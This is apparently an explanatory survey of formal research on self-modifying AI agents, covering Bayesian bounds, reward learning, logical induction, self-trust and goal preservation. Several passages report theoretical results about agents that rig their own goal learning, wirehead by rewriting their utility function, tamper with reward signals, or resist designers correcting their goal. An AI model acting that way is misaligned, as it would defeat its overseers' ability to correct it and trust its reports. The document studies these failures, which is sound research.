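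Designers can make this less likely by including more hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter's framework includes every world-model that a computer can approximate, which would cover almost any environment. But the weights still have to add up to 1. A common rule halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in the program that describes it, so a 1,000-bit program gets a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹. For a 99% guarantee, α would have to be below 10⁻³⁰³, and the guardrail would have to account for a vast number of far-fetched hypotheses.

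The guarantee weakens gradually as the agent's starting weight on the truth falls. *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes* (2020) shows that for Gaussian processes, a common family of statistical models, a slightly worse prior widens the estimates only slightly. Prior knowledge that gives the truth even a moderate weight is therefore very valuable.

No computer could carry out the calculations for such a large set of hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter say their agent is practical only with very simple models. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate the weights and to search for cautious hypotheses. However, the supermartingale result covers only exact weights. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for the networks' errors and how to stop an agent from learning to propose actions that exploit them.

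### Beliefs that pass through self-modification

These theorems hold for any number of observations, but they assume that the same program keeps processing those observations correctly. Suppose a self-modification introduces a bug that lowers the odds of the true hypothesis by one part in a million at every update. After ten million updates on evidence that favours neither side, those odds have fallen to about 0.005% of their original value. By then the agent may have discarded the only hypothesis that would have let it foresee a disaster.

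The bound still holds after self-modification if each successor inherits the current weights and continues to update them by Bayes' rule. The supermartingale then continues from its current value, and one application of Ville's inequality covers the whole chain of successors. An agent could try to prove that a faster program for updating gives exactly the same weights as the old one, much as Milawa proves that a new checker accepts only what the original could have proved.

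A successor may also need hypotheses its predecessor lacked. If it gives 1% of the total weight to new hypotheses, the true hypothesis loses 1% of its weight, and a thousand such additions would leave it with about 0.004% of its original weight. An error budget solves this too, by keeping the combined share of all additions below 1%. Discarding hypotheses to save computation is more dangerous, because one mistake can permanently eliminate the true hypothesis.

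Like AIXI, Cohen and Hutter's agent is not part of the world it reasons about. To exactly predict a world that contains the agent, a hypothesis would have to predict the agent's own calculations, which involve running all its hypotheses. Such an agent generally can't include a model of something as large as itself. The agent's rule for choosing actions also needs protection, because a successor with perfect beliefs could still stop being pessimistic.

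### Learned goals can wander

Some agents learn their goals from people instead of starting with fixed ones. Such an agent might assign weights to several reward functions, each of which scores every possible history, and update the weights as it learns what people want.

A Bayesian agent's weight on each goal is a martingale under the agent's own predictions, which means the agent expects the weight to stay the same on average. If it expected the weight to rise, it should have raised it already. Ville's inequality then limits the probability that the weight ever changes by a large amount. For example, an agent that gives a goal a weight of 1% should see at most a 2% chance of ever giving it 50%.

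But a martingale can move far from its starting value even though its expected value stays the same. An agent that starts out evenly divided on whether its user wants flowers or vegetables may be certain of one answer by the end of a short conversation. The probability it assigns to flowers is then either 0% or 100%, and the average of the two outcomes is still 50%. Here the designers wanted the change, but the same numbers could describe an agent that picked its goal by tossing a coin, so the martingale property alone can't distinguish learning from value drift.

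A further problem is that the agent's actions can affect which goal it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal the parent names. A successful banker earns 10 points and a successful doctor earns 1. A child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" can choose the easier goal by asking the mother.

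Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. A process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the expected final reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows. For any single policy, this expectation is automatically a martingale, like an agent's chance of never failing. Unriggability is a stronger condition because it means the agent cannot shift the expectation towards a preferred goal by choosing a different policy.

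They also define a stricter property. A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the reward function, or at least its probabilities, and the agent merely learns about those facts. If the two parents always agree, for example, the child who asks only learns what both think. In the simplest case, a single fact determines which goal is right. If the agent's hypotheses include that fact, the first supermartingale applies, and the right goal will probably keep some weight forever.

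### What unriggable learning protects

An agent with a riggable process may give up points to get an easier goal. Suppose the child loses 1 point by asking the mother, whichever goal results. The child still prefers to ask her, because scoring 9 points as a banker is better than scoring 1 as a doctor. Yet if either goal were held fixed, asking the father would have scored higher. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a loss that is certain under all its possible goals. For every riggable process, they show that some relabelling of the goals would lead the agent to accept such a loss.

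Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. In one chess example, a coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and its goal is normally for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can press a switch that reverses the goal but not the side it plays. Whether or not it presses the switch, there is a 50% chance that its goal will be a win for white, so the expected reward function is unchanged and the process is unriggable. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent presses the switch.

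The martingale condition holds exactly, yet in every game the agent ends up pursuing the opposite of what its designers wanted. Unriggability protects the average goal across possible histories, but it doesn't ensure that the agent has the right goal in the one that occurs.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove that, over a large enough set of possible environments, every unriggable process has the same expected reward function as some uninfluenceable one. The equivalent goals can be strange. For example, if all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, one such goal is 1.5 times the banker's score minus 0.5 times the doctor's.

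One proposal for making any learning process uninfluenceable is to define the goal by what would have happened under a fixed default policy. For instance, people could tell an agent to pursue the goal they would have written down an hour from now if they had never switched it on. The agent can still write a note of its own, but it learns nothing from doing so about what they would have written.

They tested this in a small grid where an agent can walk to either parent, some money or a stethoscope. The agent loses 0.1 points per move. The counterfactual agent's goal is whatever the mother would say if asked, and the standard agent's goal comes from the first parent it reaches. If it asks neither parent, it gives both goals equal weight. The table shows how their best policies score when the mother's answer is taken as the correct goal.

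| What the parents would say | Standard agent, by its own measure | Standard agent, by the correct goal | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent knows what the mother will say but still walks over to ask her, because only her answer can settle its goal. In the second, it avoids both parents and takes the money, because asking would commit it to being a doctor. Both processes are riggable. The third is unriggable, but the agent asks the father because he is closer, and pursues the wrong goal whenever the parents disagree. The standard agent's learning is uninfluenceable only in the last case, where the two agents do equally well.

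The counterfactual method requires designers to choose the right default policy in advance and to define what counts as asking or as a parent, in terms that remain meaningful as the agent's understanding of the world changes. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent can influence those people. Protecting the process against manipulation therefore makes it harder to correct mistakes later. They suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to change.

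## Logical inductors: trust in later beliefs without a proof

The Bayesian bounds concern what an agent learns by observing the world. An agent can also change its mind by thinking for longer, and a self-improving agent has to decide whether to rely on conclusions it will later reach this way. Because of Löb's theorem, it can't prove in general that those conclusions will be true. It might still judge them very likely if it can assign probabilities to mathematical statements and to statements about its own beliefs.

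### A system that describes its own probabilities

The logician Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that a consistent system that includes arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would also contain a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not true", which leads to a contradiction whether it is true or false. In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found what MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes as a "loophole" in this theorem. They replaced truth with a function P that gives every sentence a probability, including sentences that mention P. The function obeys the ordinary laws of probability and a reflection rule:

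if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

In other words, the system is certain of any range that its own probability for φ lies strictly inside.

The hard case is a sentence such as "you assign me a probability below 30%". Suppose the system gives it 20%. By the reflection rule, the system is certain that this probability is below 30%, so it should give the sentence 100%. If the system instead gives it 40%, it is certain that the probability is above 30%, so it should give the sentence 0%. The same reasoning rules out every value except exactly 30%. At that value, the system is certain that its probability lies between 29.999% and 30.001%, but it doesn't know on which side of 30%. It gives a 30% chance to "slightly below" and a 70% chance to "exactly 30% or slightly above". The sentence is true only in the first case, so 30% is the right probability.

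This result did not yield a tiling agent. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem to show that a suitable P exists, but it gives no way to compute it, and an agent can't act on probabilities it can't compute. The system is also subject to a version of the procrastination paradox. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of a later MIRI workshop, mentions this flaw and leaves open whether the system overcomes the Löbian obstacle.

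*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves a limit on how far such a system can trust itself. Let E be the claim that the system obeys both the laws of probability and the reflection rule. E is true, but the system must give it a probability of zero. The proof uses a sentence G that is equivalent to "the system gives 'if E, then G' a probability below 1".

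1. Suppose E and G are both true. By G, the probability of "if E, then G" is below 1. By E, the system is certain of this, so it is certain of G, and therefore of "if E, then G". This is a contradiction, so E implies that G is false.
2. The system can follow this reasoning. If it gave E a probability of 5%, it would give "if E, then G" a probability of 95%.
3. Since 95% is below 1, the reflection rule makes the system certain of G, and therefore certain that E is false. But it was supposed to give E a probability of 5%.

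An agent that wanted to approve a successor with the same P on the grounds that P is well behaved would have to give those grounds no weight.

### Prices for mathematical statements

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about mathematics. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian has to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation.

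Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, replaced this demand with a weaker one that a computer can meet. They treat probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the price on day n is 70 cents, the system gives the sentence a probability of 70% that day. A slow deductive process also outputs theorems over time. By day n, for example, it might have output every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

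A trader is a program that takes the prices each day and outputs how many shares to buy or sell. It is efficiently computable if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. Many shares are still unsettled on any given day, so a trader's holdings have many possible values, one for each way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if these possible values never fall below some fixed limit but can rise above every limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

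Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Until the proof appears, the trader risks only the limited amount it has spent. After that, it makes 50 cents a day without risk, so it exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from sentences that no one will ever prove. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem, but neither A nor B can be proved separately. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents each and ten of B at 30 cents each, spending $5. Once "A or B" is proved, at least one of the two holdings must be worth $10, so the trader is at least $5 ahead. To avoid exploitation, the prices of related sentences must be consistent with each other, and the prices of theorems must be accurate.

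### The algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process by giving an algorithm that computes the prices. Each day it does the following:

1. It takes the next few programs from a list of all efficiently computable traders, and adds them to the traders it already simulates.
2. It limits each trader's possible losses to a budget, by scaling down any order that could exceed it. It has to try many budgets, because it can't know how much a successful trader would need to risk.
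3. It combines the orders into one large order, giving less weight to traders that come later in the list.
4. It searches for prices at which the combined order on day n can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true.
5. It publishes these prices and moves on to the next day.

Step 4 looks circular, since the order depends on the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by requiring each trader's order to vary continuously with prices, so that a tiny change in price causes only a small change in the order. For example, a trader might buy shares when the price is below 80 cents and sell them when it is above, in amounts that shrink to zero as the price approaches 80 cents. At 80 cents, it doesn't trade. When there are many sentences, the prices can all be adjusted at once, rising for everything the combined trader wants to buy and falling for everything it wants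 to sell, while staying between zero and $1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices stays unchanged under this adjustment. At those prices, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at zero, so it can't make a profit. The algorithm tries one set of fractions after another until it finds prices close enough to these.

The combined trader gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … dollars, so it never makes more than $1. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, its growing profits would eventually outweigh everything the others could lose, and the combined trader would exploit the market too. Therefore, no trader on the list can exploit the market.

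### A gambler's wealth as a test of belief

This criterion is closely related to martingales. If prices are the correct probabilities given everything known so far, every purchase is a fair bet and a trader's wealth is a martingale. By Ville's inequality, a trader who can't go into debt is then unlikely to get rich. If one does get rich, that is evidence against the prices, as in an e-value test.

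Ville also proved the converse, that for any event with probability zero, some betting strategy never goes into debt and makes the gambler infinitely rich if the event happens. One can therefore judge a set of prices by whether anyone gets infinitely rich by betting at them, without mentioning chance. This is useful in mathematics, where whether a particular digit of π is a 7 is not a matter of chance. Garrabrant and colleagues consider only efficient traders because a trader with unlimited time could calculate the digit.

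Ville's inequality limits how likely a trader is to reach any given level of wealth, but the criterion for logical induction only rules out unlimited gains, so a trader may still make a very large profit. Suppose the algorithm gives the k-th trader on its list a weight of 2⁻ᵏ and a budget of $1. The combined trader makes at most $1, and the other traders together lose at most $1, so the k-th trader's weighted profit is at most $2. Its actual profit can be as high as 2ᵏ⁺¹ dollars, which is about $2.2 trillion for the 40th trader. If that trader makes 5 cents each time the inductor underrates a certain kind of theorem, the bound allows about 44 trillion such mistakes.

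### Learning patterns before the proofs arrive

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties of good reasoning from the criterion, usually by describing a trader who would get rich if the property failed. One of these, provability induction, concerns a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on that a program can write down quickly, even if the proofs are very long. For any such sequence,

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n grows

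For example, suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but there is no general proof that it always will. Running the program on the n-th input proves that the output for that input is 0, 1 or 2. Even if this run takes 2ⁿ days, for large enough n the inductor is nearly certain of the result by day n.

The reason is that a trader could buy a share of φₙ whenever its price is below 95 cents, wait for the proof and then look for another bargain. Each share would earn at least 5 cents, and the trader would never risk more than $1 at a time. If such bargains never stopped appearing, the trader's profit would have no limit. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them.

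An inductor also learns to trust the axioms it reasons from. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability that PA has no contradiction with a proof of at most f(n) symbols approaches 1 as n grows. The same is true of ZFC, a stronger theory, if ZFC is consistent. The inductor also learns to reject inconsistent theories that a program can list quickly, often long before deduction reaches a contradiction. Its probability that PA is consistent, with no limit on proof length, approaches a value strictly between 0 and 1, because PA can neither prove nor refute that claim.

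The restricted claims might be enough for the water tank's controller. As in the consistency waterfall, an overflow at step 500 would contradict the replacement's proof that the tank never overflows, producing a contradiction of limited length. An inductor that is nearly certain there are no contradictions of that length can be nearly certain that the tank won't overflow by step 500, without needing the replacement to use a weaker theory.

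The procrastination paradox is also less severe when the claims have deadlines. If no agent ever presses the button, the inductor's probability that someone will press it within f(n) steps approaches zero for any computable f. But if PA can't refute the claim that someone will press it eventually, the probability of that claim stays above zero forever. An agent that cared only about this open-ended claim might keep waiting.

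### Beliefs about present and future beliefs

A logical inductor can also assign probabilities to statements about its own prices. If its price for φₙ on day n is clearly inside or clearly outside a given range, the inductor becomes nearly certain of that fact the same day, with an error that shrinks to zero as n grows. If it is given a new version of the 30% sentence each day, about that day's price, its prices for these sentences approach 30%, because traders would buy at a much lower price and sell at a much higher one. The inductor thus satisfies something close to the 2013 reflection rule, with probabilities that a computer can calculate.

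Its beliefs about later prices follow a similar pattern. Let P_now be the inductor's probabilities on day n, let P_later be its probabilities on some later day f(n), and let E_now be the average it expects today. Then

P_now(φ) ≈ E_now[P_later(φ)]

where the difference approaches zero as n grows. The inductor won't keep giving a sentence 60% while expecting to give it 80% tomorrow. By its own reckoning, its future prices are approximately a martingale.

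The self-trust theorem is stronger. Roughly, it states that

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

where ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that approaches zero". If the inductor supposes that it will later be more than 95% sure of φ, it should already be at least about 95% sure of φ on that supposition, even if φ now seems unlikely. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, list this trust in later reasoning among the main consequences of the criterion.

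In its exact form, the theorem uses a soft threshold. Let s be 0 if the later probability is p or lower, and let it rise smoothly to 1 as that probability moves slightly above p. Writing [φ] for 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false, the theorem is

E_now([φ] × s) ≳ p × E_now(s)

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 40% chance that it will later be more than 95% sure a new controller is safe. If the soft threshold makes no difference, the theorem implies that the agent must assign a probability of at least about 38% to the controller being safe and the agent later being that sure. The agent doesn't need to know what reasoning would convince its later self.

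The remaining error matters when the agent thinks it is unlikely to become confident later. If it assigns only a 0.05% probability to later being sure, the right-hand side is 0.0475%. An error of 0.1% would then let it assume that its later self will be wrong every time it is sure. The theorem guarantees that the error eventually becomes small enough to prevent this, but gives no bound on how long this takes.

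### Why Löb's theorem allows this trust

Löb's theorem concerns a system that proves "if I prove P, then P is true". The self-trust theorem replaces proof with high probability and allows a small error, and Löb's argument breaks down as a result. To see where, take P to be "0 = 1" and consider this sentence:

L: "If the inductor later gives L a probability above 95%, then 0 = 1."

Since 0 = 1 is false, L amounts to "the inductor will not later give L a probability above 95%". In the original argument, a system that trusts its proofs can use a sentence like this to prove a falsehood. Here, self-trust requires the inductor to give L a probability of at least about 95%, conditional on L's later probability being clearly above 95%. But L is false in those cases. The inductor can still satisfy self-trust by giving almost no chance to a later probability clearly above 95%, because the later probability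 will settle extremely close to 95%, and no efficient trader can predict whether it will be above or below.

This requires the soft threshold. Suppose the inductor gives a 5% chance to the later probability being very slightly above 95%. With a sharp threshold, self-trust would require it to give at least a 4.75% chance (95% of 5%) to this happening and L being true. The correct figure is zero, because L is false in those cases. The soft threshold gives such cases almost no weight. The inductor can therefore expect its later self to be wrong about a paradoxical sentence and still trust it about whether a program will halt.

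A logical inductor trusts its later beliefs only approximately, for sequences of sentences that a program can write down quickly, and only after it has had enough time to learn. This is weaker than a proof of soundness, which would let an agent rely on all of its successor's conclusions at once.

### Measured against the useful properties of logic

A logical inductor can trust reasoning that nobody has seen yet. Of the features of proof that a rival method might need, this is the one it most clearly has. This supports the Open Philanthropy reviewer's suspicion that probabilistic reasoners could avoid MIRI's problem with self-trust. It also supports Soares's reply that someone would have to work out how, since the 2013 system also used probabilities and failed.

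The inductor does less well on lasting reliability, because its theorems describe what happens in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor even if you change its prices on a finite number of days. For example, you could set every price to zero on day 23. If an agent used the inductor that day to estimate the probability that a modification would destroy its goal, it would get zero and might go ahead. The theorems would still hold, but the agent might never get its goal back.

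Betting can give a stronger result when proofs arrive quickly. Suppose the proof of each φₙ appears on the following day, and a trader buys one share every day. The trader never has more than one unsettled share, so it can lose at most $1, and its long-run profit is the total amount by which the prices fell short of $1. Since it can't exploit the market, this total is finite. A lasting guarantee requires a finite sum of errors, although here nobody knows in advance how large the sum will be. The argument fails when proofs take a long time, because the trader's money is tied up. If the n-th proof arrives on day 2ⁿ, for example, this kind of trader can't rule out a shortfall of 1/n on day n, and these shortfalls add up without limit. Self-trust matters most in such cases, where an agent has to act long before it could check the proof.

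Logical induction isn't monotonic either. A price can rise to 99% and later fall to 1%, so an agent may regret approving a successor. Each price converges, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. Conditioning the prices on a new axiom also gives another logical inductor, so adding axioms is safe in that sense. Neither result undoes an earlier approval, and the approximate martingale property doesn't bound the total risk. Ville's inequality requires the condition on the expected change to hold exactly at every step, or the errors to have a known finite sum, and the theorems guarantee neither.

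Yudkowsky wanted guarantees that would survive a change of context, and the inductor partly provides them. Its guarantees don't require sentences to come from one unchanging source, and they cover any pattern of theorems that an efficient program can generate. In the limit, the inductor can also predict sequences of observations about as well as a universal predictor, which gives some weight to every computable pattern. But after a change of context, it may need an unknown amount of time to learn the new pattern.

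The greatest advantage of a proof is that it is easy to check. No comparable check exists for a probability of 99%. Changing finitely many prices doesn't affect whether a system meets the logical induction criterion, so any finite record of prices could have come from some logical inductor. Testing therefore can't show whether a system is a logical inductor. Engineers would have to verify the algorithm itself, as Davis and Myreen did with Milawa.

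### From an ideal reasoner to a self-modifying agent

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". To check one set of prices for an order involving 100 sentences, it may have to consider 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations of true and false. It searches blindly for a set of prices that works, and repeats the search every day with more traders. It also doesn't prioritize questions, so an agent can't direct it towards the one sentence that matters for its next action.

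The self-trust theorem compares the same algorithm on two days. A successor that edited the algorithm would produce different prices, and the theorem wouldn't apply to them. An agent could handle one kind of edit by proving that a faster program always calculates the same prices. If the edit introduced a new method of reasoning, the agent would have to judge the method's claims by their record, as Hardy did with Ramanujan's. Provability induction covers this case if every claim is a theorem. If one claim in a billion is false, the inductor can be right to give each claim a very high probability and still approve a disastrous modification.

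The theorem is also about beliefs, not goals. An agent may correctly trust its successor to know which actions produce diamonds, even if the successor has stopped wanting diamonds. The agent could use a logical inductor to estimate the probability that the successor keeps the original goal, but it would first need to express "keeps the goal" as a formal sentence. A tiling agent has the same limitation. A logical inductor could help an agent judge whether a formal safety condition holds before anyone has found a proof, but it can't show that the condition captures what people value.

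### Estimators that can't predict their own errors

Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Andrea Lincoln, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu sought a related kind of consistency that would not be limited to the long run. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) concerns a hypothetical algorithm G that estimates a mathematical quantity Y from a set of arguments. These arguments needn't be proofs, and can point out a relevant pattern or part of a calculation. G's estimate may change as it receives more arguments.

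Iterated estimation is the requirement that

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

whenever the arguments in Π′ are all included in Π. The inner estimate uses all the arguments, and the outer one predicts that estimate from only some of them. Suppose Y is the number of times that a tank would overflow in 1,000 simulated storms. One argument suggests that a tenth of the storms cause an overflow, so G's estimate is 100. A second argument consists of the exact results for the first 500 storms. If these contain 80 overflows, the estimate might rise to 130, and if they contain 20, it might fall to 70. Before using the second argument, G should estimate that its revised answer will be 100. If it expected to say 110 instead, it should already say 110.

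In probability theory, the law of iterated expectations makes a Bayesian's successive estimates a martingale. A logical inductor satisfies a similar law, with an error that shrinks over time. Christiano and colleagues want G to satisfy such a law exactly, for every quantity and every set of arguments. An agent would then have no unknown early period in which its expectations about its own later estimates might be badly wrong.

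They also propose a stronger, related condition called error orthogonality. It requires that, by G's own estimate, the error in one answer be uncorrelated with other answers G could give using the arguments it already had. For example, if G tends to underestimate overflows when its rainfall estimate is high, its error is partly predictable, and it could use the rainfall estimate to correct its answer.

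These conditions concern only whether G's estimates are consistent with one another. An algorithm that always answers zero satisfies both, since its estimate of every later estimate, and of every error, is also zero. Christiano and colleagues therefore also consider accuracy, which roughly requires G's errors to average zero over a range of problems. They found obstacles to this in two estimation problems and did not produce a general estimator with all the properties they wanted.

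## Expected-utility agents that choose to keep their goals

Self-trust concerns an agent's beliefs, but its goal may persist because, as the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, agents have an incentive to preserve their own preferences. For example, an agent that wants diamonds can expect fewer of them if its successor wants something else. If he is right, an agent's ordinary decision rule already protects its goal.

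*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turns this argument into a theorem and identifies two kinds of agent for which the argument fails.

### Three ways to value the future

In this model, the agent takes an ordinary action at every step and also chooses the policy that will act at the next step. A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions based on everything observed so far. The agent can keep its present policy or switch to any other that has a name, such as any computer program. It can also replace its utility function, and its successor will then act on the new one.

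The utility function scores each step from 0 to 1, and a discount factor γ reduces the weight of later steps. The total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and scores points for winning. A bug lets it type a command that changes its utility function to one that always gives the maximum score. Suppose the agent expects a total of 60 if it goes on playing normally. After the change, it would have no reason to play well, and would earn only 10 by the original scoring. Whether it types the command depends on how it values the future:

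| Type of agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to act | Value of not typing the command | Value of typing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new one | Its present one | 60 | 100 |
| Ignorant | The present one | Its present one | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic | The present one | The new one | 60 | 10 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that switching to a utility function that always gives the maximum score is an optimal policy for a hedonistic agent in any environment. They worry most about this agent because, after the switch, it might care only about surviving to keep receiving that score.

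The ignorant agent is indifferent to typing the command because it overlooks how the command would affect its later moves, so it might type it by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to avoid typing it.

### Why a perfect optimiser keeps its goal

According to the theorem, if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function in every situation the agent actually reaches.

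The proof considers one handover at a time. Suppose the present version acts optimally and is considering a successor that would act less well after one possible observation. The model gives every observation a positive probability, so this successor has a lower expected score than the original policy, which is also available. The agent therefore rejects it and accepts only successors that act optimally. The same argument then applies to the next handover.

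No handover lowers the expected score, so even a billion of them don't lower it. The agent may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for example to run faster. Designers don't need to penalize self-modification in the utility function, and doing so would also discourage harmless changes. Hibbard showed in 2012 that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. That result is weaker because it also holds for ignorant agents, which have other optimal policies that ruin them.

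The theorem relies heavily on perfect optimisation. An agent that can calculate the exact expected score of every possible successor doesn't have the tiling agents' problem of trusting a successor whose actions it can't predict. By the Vingean principle, no real agent could calculate that score for a successor cleverer than itself.

The agent must also know which of its actions would modify it. Everitt and colleagues mention a Mars rover that damages its own computer by driving into a rock. If the rover doesn't know that hitting a rock can do this, it is in the same position as the ignorant agent.

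A further assumption is that observations and scores depend only on what the agent does, not on which program or utility function made it do so. This assumption fails if others can read the agent's code. Suppose an agent wants diamonds, and a collector offers it a million of them if it changes its goal to wanting stamps. If the agent could otherwise expect only half a million diamonds, accepting the offer is the best way to serve its original goal, even though it means giving that goal up.

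Even when the assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the agent will preserve its utility function, not the observations that feed into it. The chess agent could still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins. Everitt and colleagues add that a realistic agent will resist designers who want to correct a badly specified goal. If the designers want the utility function to change as the agent learns, the agent will want to modify itself so that it stops learning.

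### How a small mistake can grow

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps this model but makes the agent imperfect. The agent may choose slightly suboptimal actions, have a slightly wrong utility function, hold slightly wrong beliefs or discount the future too steeply. The worst-case loss grows with time only when the fault is suboptimal actions, and it can grow exponentially.

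Suppose that at the first step, the agent's expected total is at most ε below the best possible. Tětek and colleagues prove that by step t, its expected loss over the rest of the future can be about

ε/γᵗ⁻¹

up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ), at which point it has lost everything. The reason is that a loss of L at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹ × L from the first step. An agent can therefore meet its standard at the start while planning a very large loss much later.

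Their example uses an agent with two buttons, one that scores 1 and one that scores 0. Let γ be 0.99 and ε be 0.01, so the agent may fall short of the maximum by one part in 10,000. Version 1 presses the good button and hands over to version 2, which does the same, and so on up to version 917. Version 918 and all its successors press the bad button forever. Seen from the first step, this costs 100 × 0.99⁹¹⁷, or 0.0099, which is within the limit. The loss looks very different to someone who arrives later:

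| Step | Loss over the rest of the future, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 250 | 0.12 |
| 500 | 1.5 |
| 700 | 11 |
| 900 | 83 |
| 918 | 100 |

Steeper discounting makes the failure happen sooner. If γ is 0.9 and the agent may still miss the maximum by one part in 10,000, the bad button can take over at step 89. If γ is 0.999999, it can't take over until after about nine million steps, which is still far short of a billion. With that γ, keeping the loss at step one billion below 1% of the maximum would require an initial error below about 10⁻⁴³⁶ of the maximum, whereas an error of 0.37% would be small enough with γ at 1 − 10⁻⁹. An agent that must stay reliable for a billion steps therefore has to give weight to outcomes a billion steps away.

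A fixed program with a timer could also produce this result by pressing the good button 917 times and then switching, and it would still pass the test at step 1. Tětek and colleagues compare their agent with unmodified agents that stay within ε of the best in every situation they meet. If every successor met that standard, judged by the original goal, their agent's loss would never exceed ε either. But the first agent can meet the standard without choosing a successor that does.

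A rare event can hide a loss in the same way. With the same numbers, a modification that ruins everything after a one-in-10,000 observation lowers the expected total by only about 0.01. An agent that tolerates small errors may accept it.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent will deteriorate like this. They show that near-perfect optimisation at the start isn't enough for a guarantee.

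### Errors that don't grow but can be large

The other imperfections don't get worse over time, because these agents still optimise perfectly. By the 2016 theorem, they keep their slightly wrong goal or beliefs, so later versions are no further from the truth than the first. The worst possible loss can nevertheless be very large:

| What is wrong | Size of the error | Worst-case loss, as a share of the maximum |
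|---|---|---|
| Utility function | Each step's score is off by up to 0.01 | 2% |
| Beliefs | Each predicted probability is off by up to 0.01 | Between 66% and 99.5% |
| Discounting | The agent discounts by 1% per step instead of 0.1% | 87% |

The first two rows use a γ of 0.99. In the example for beliefs, an agent must use one of two pipes at every step and gets nothing more once a pipe bursts. It thinks each pipe has a 1% chance of bursting each time it is used, but one never bursts and the other has a 2% chance. The agent has no reason to prefer the safe pipe, and if it always uses the other one, it loses about two thirds of the possible total.

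An agent that discounts by 1% per step places half its total weight on the first 69 steps, so it will accept a score of zero on every later step in exchange for full scores on those 69.

When an agent has several of these faults, its worst-case loss is at most the sum of the worst-case losses from each, and only the part due to imperfect optimisation grows. This calculation assumes fixed limits on the errors in the agent's knowledge, but those limits would also rise if each self-modification slightly damaged its beliefs.

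### An updateless agent that trusts its later choices

Demski has been looking for tiling results that don't require an agent to predict its successor's actions. He has said that he lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem because results about probabilities seem strong enough and need repairs that look less suspicious. He would rather prove properties of a whole system, then check what happens when the assumptions are only roughly true, than prove a safety condition for every action.

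Some recent work uses updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it made its current observation. In a standard example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Agreeing to pay is worth $45 on average. An ordinary agent that has just seen heads refuses, because paying now only loses money, so before the toss it would want to modify itself into an agent that pays. A UDT agent already pays after heads, so it has no need to make this change.

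This suggests that UDT should tile, but the LessWrong post *In Defense of Open Minded UDT* noted that no theorem showing this was known. *Understanding Trust*, by Demski and colleagues, gave the first such theorems as mathematical sketches.

Their easiest theorem is for a version of UDT that chooses its whole policy at once. If only outward behaviour affects the outcome, a self-modifying policy is worth no more than its effective policy, which behaves the same way without self-modification. However, the agent has to work out all its future choices in advance, which the Vingean principle rules out for any clever agent.

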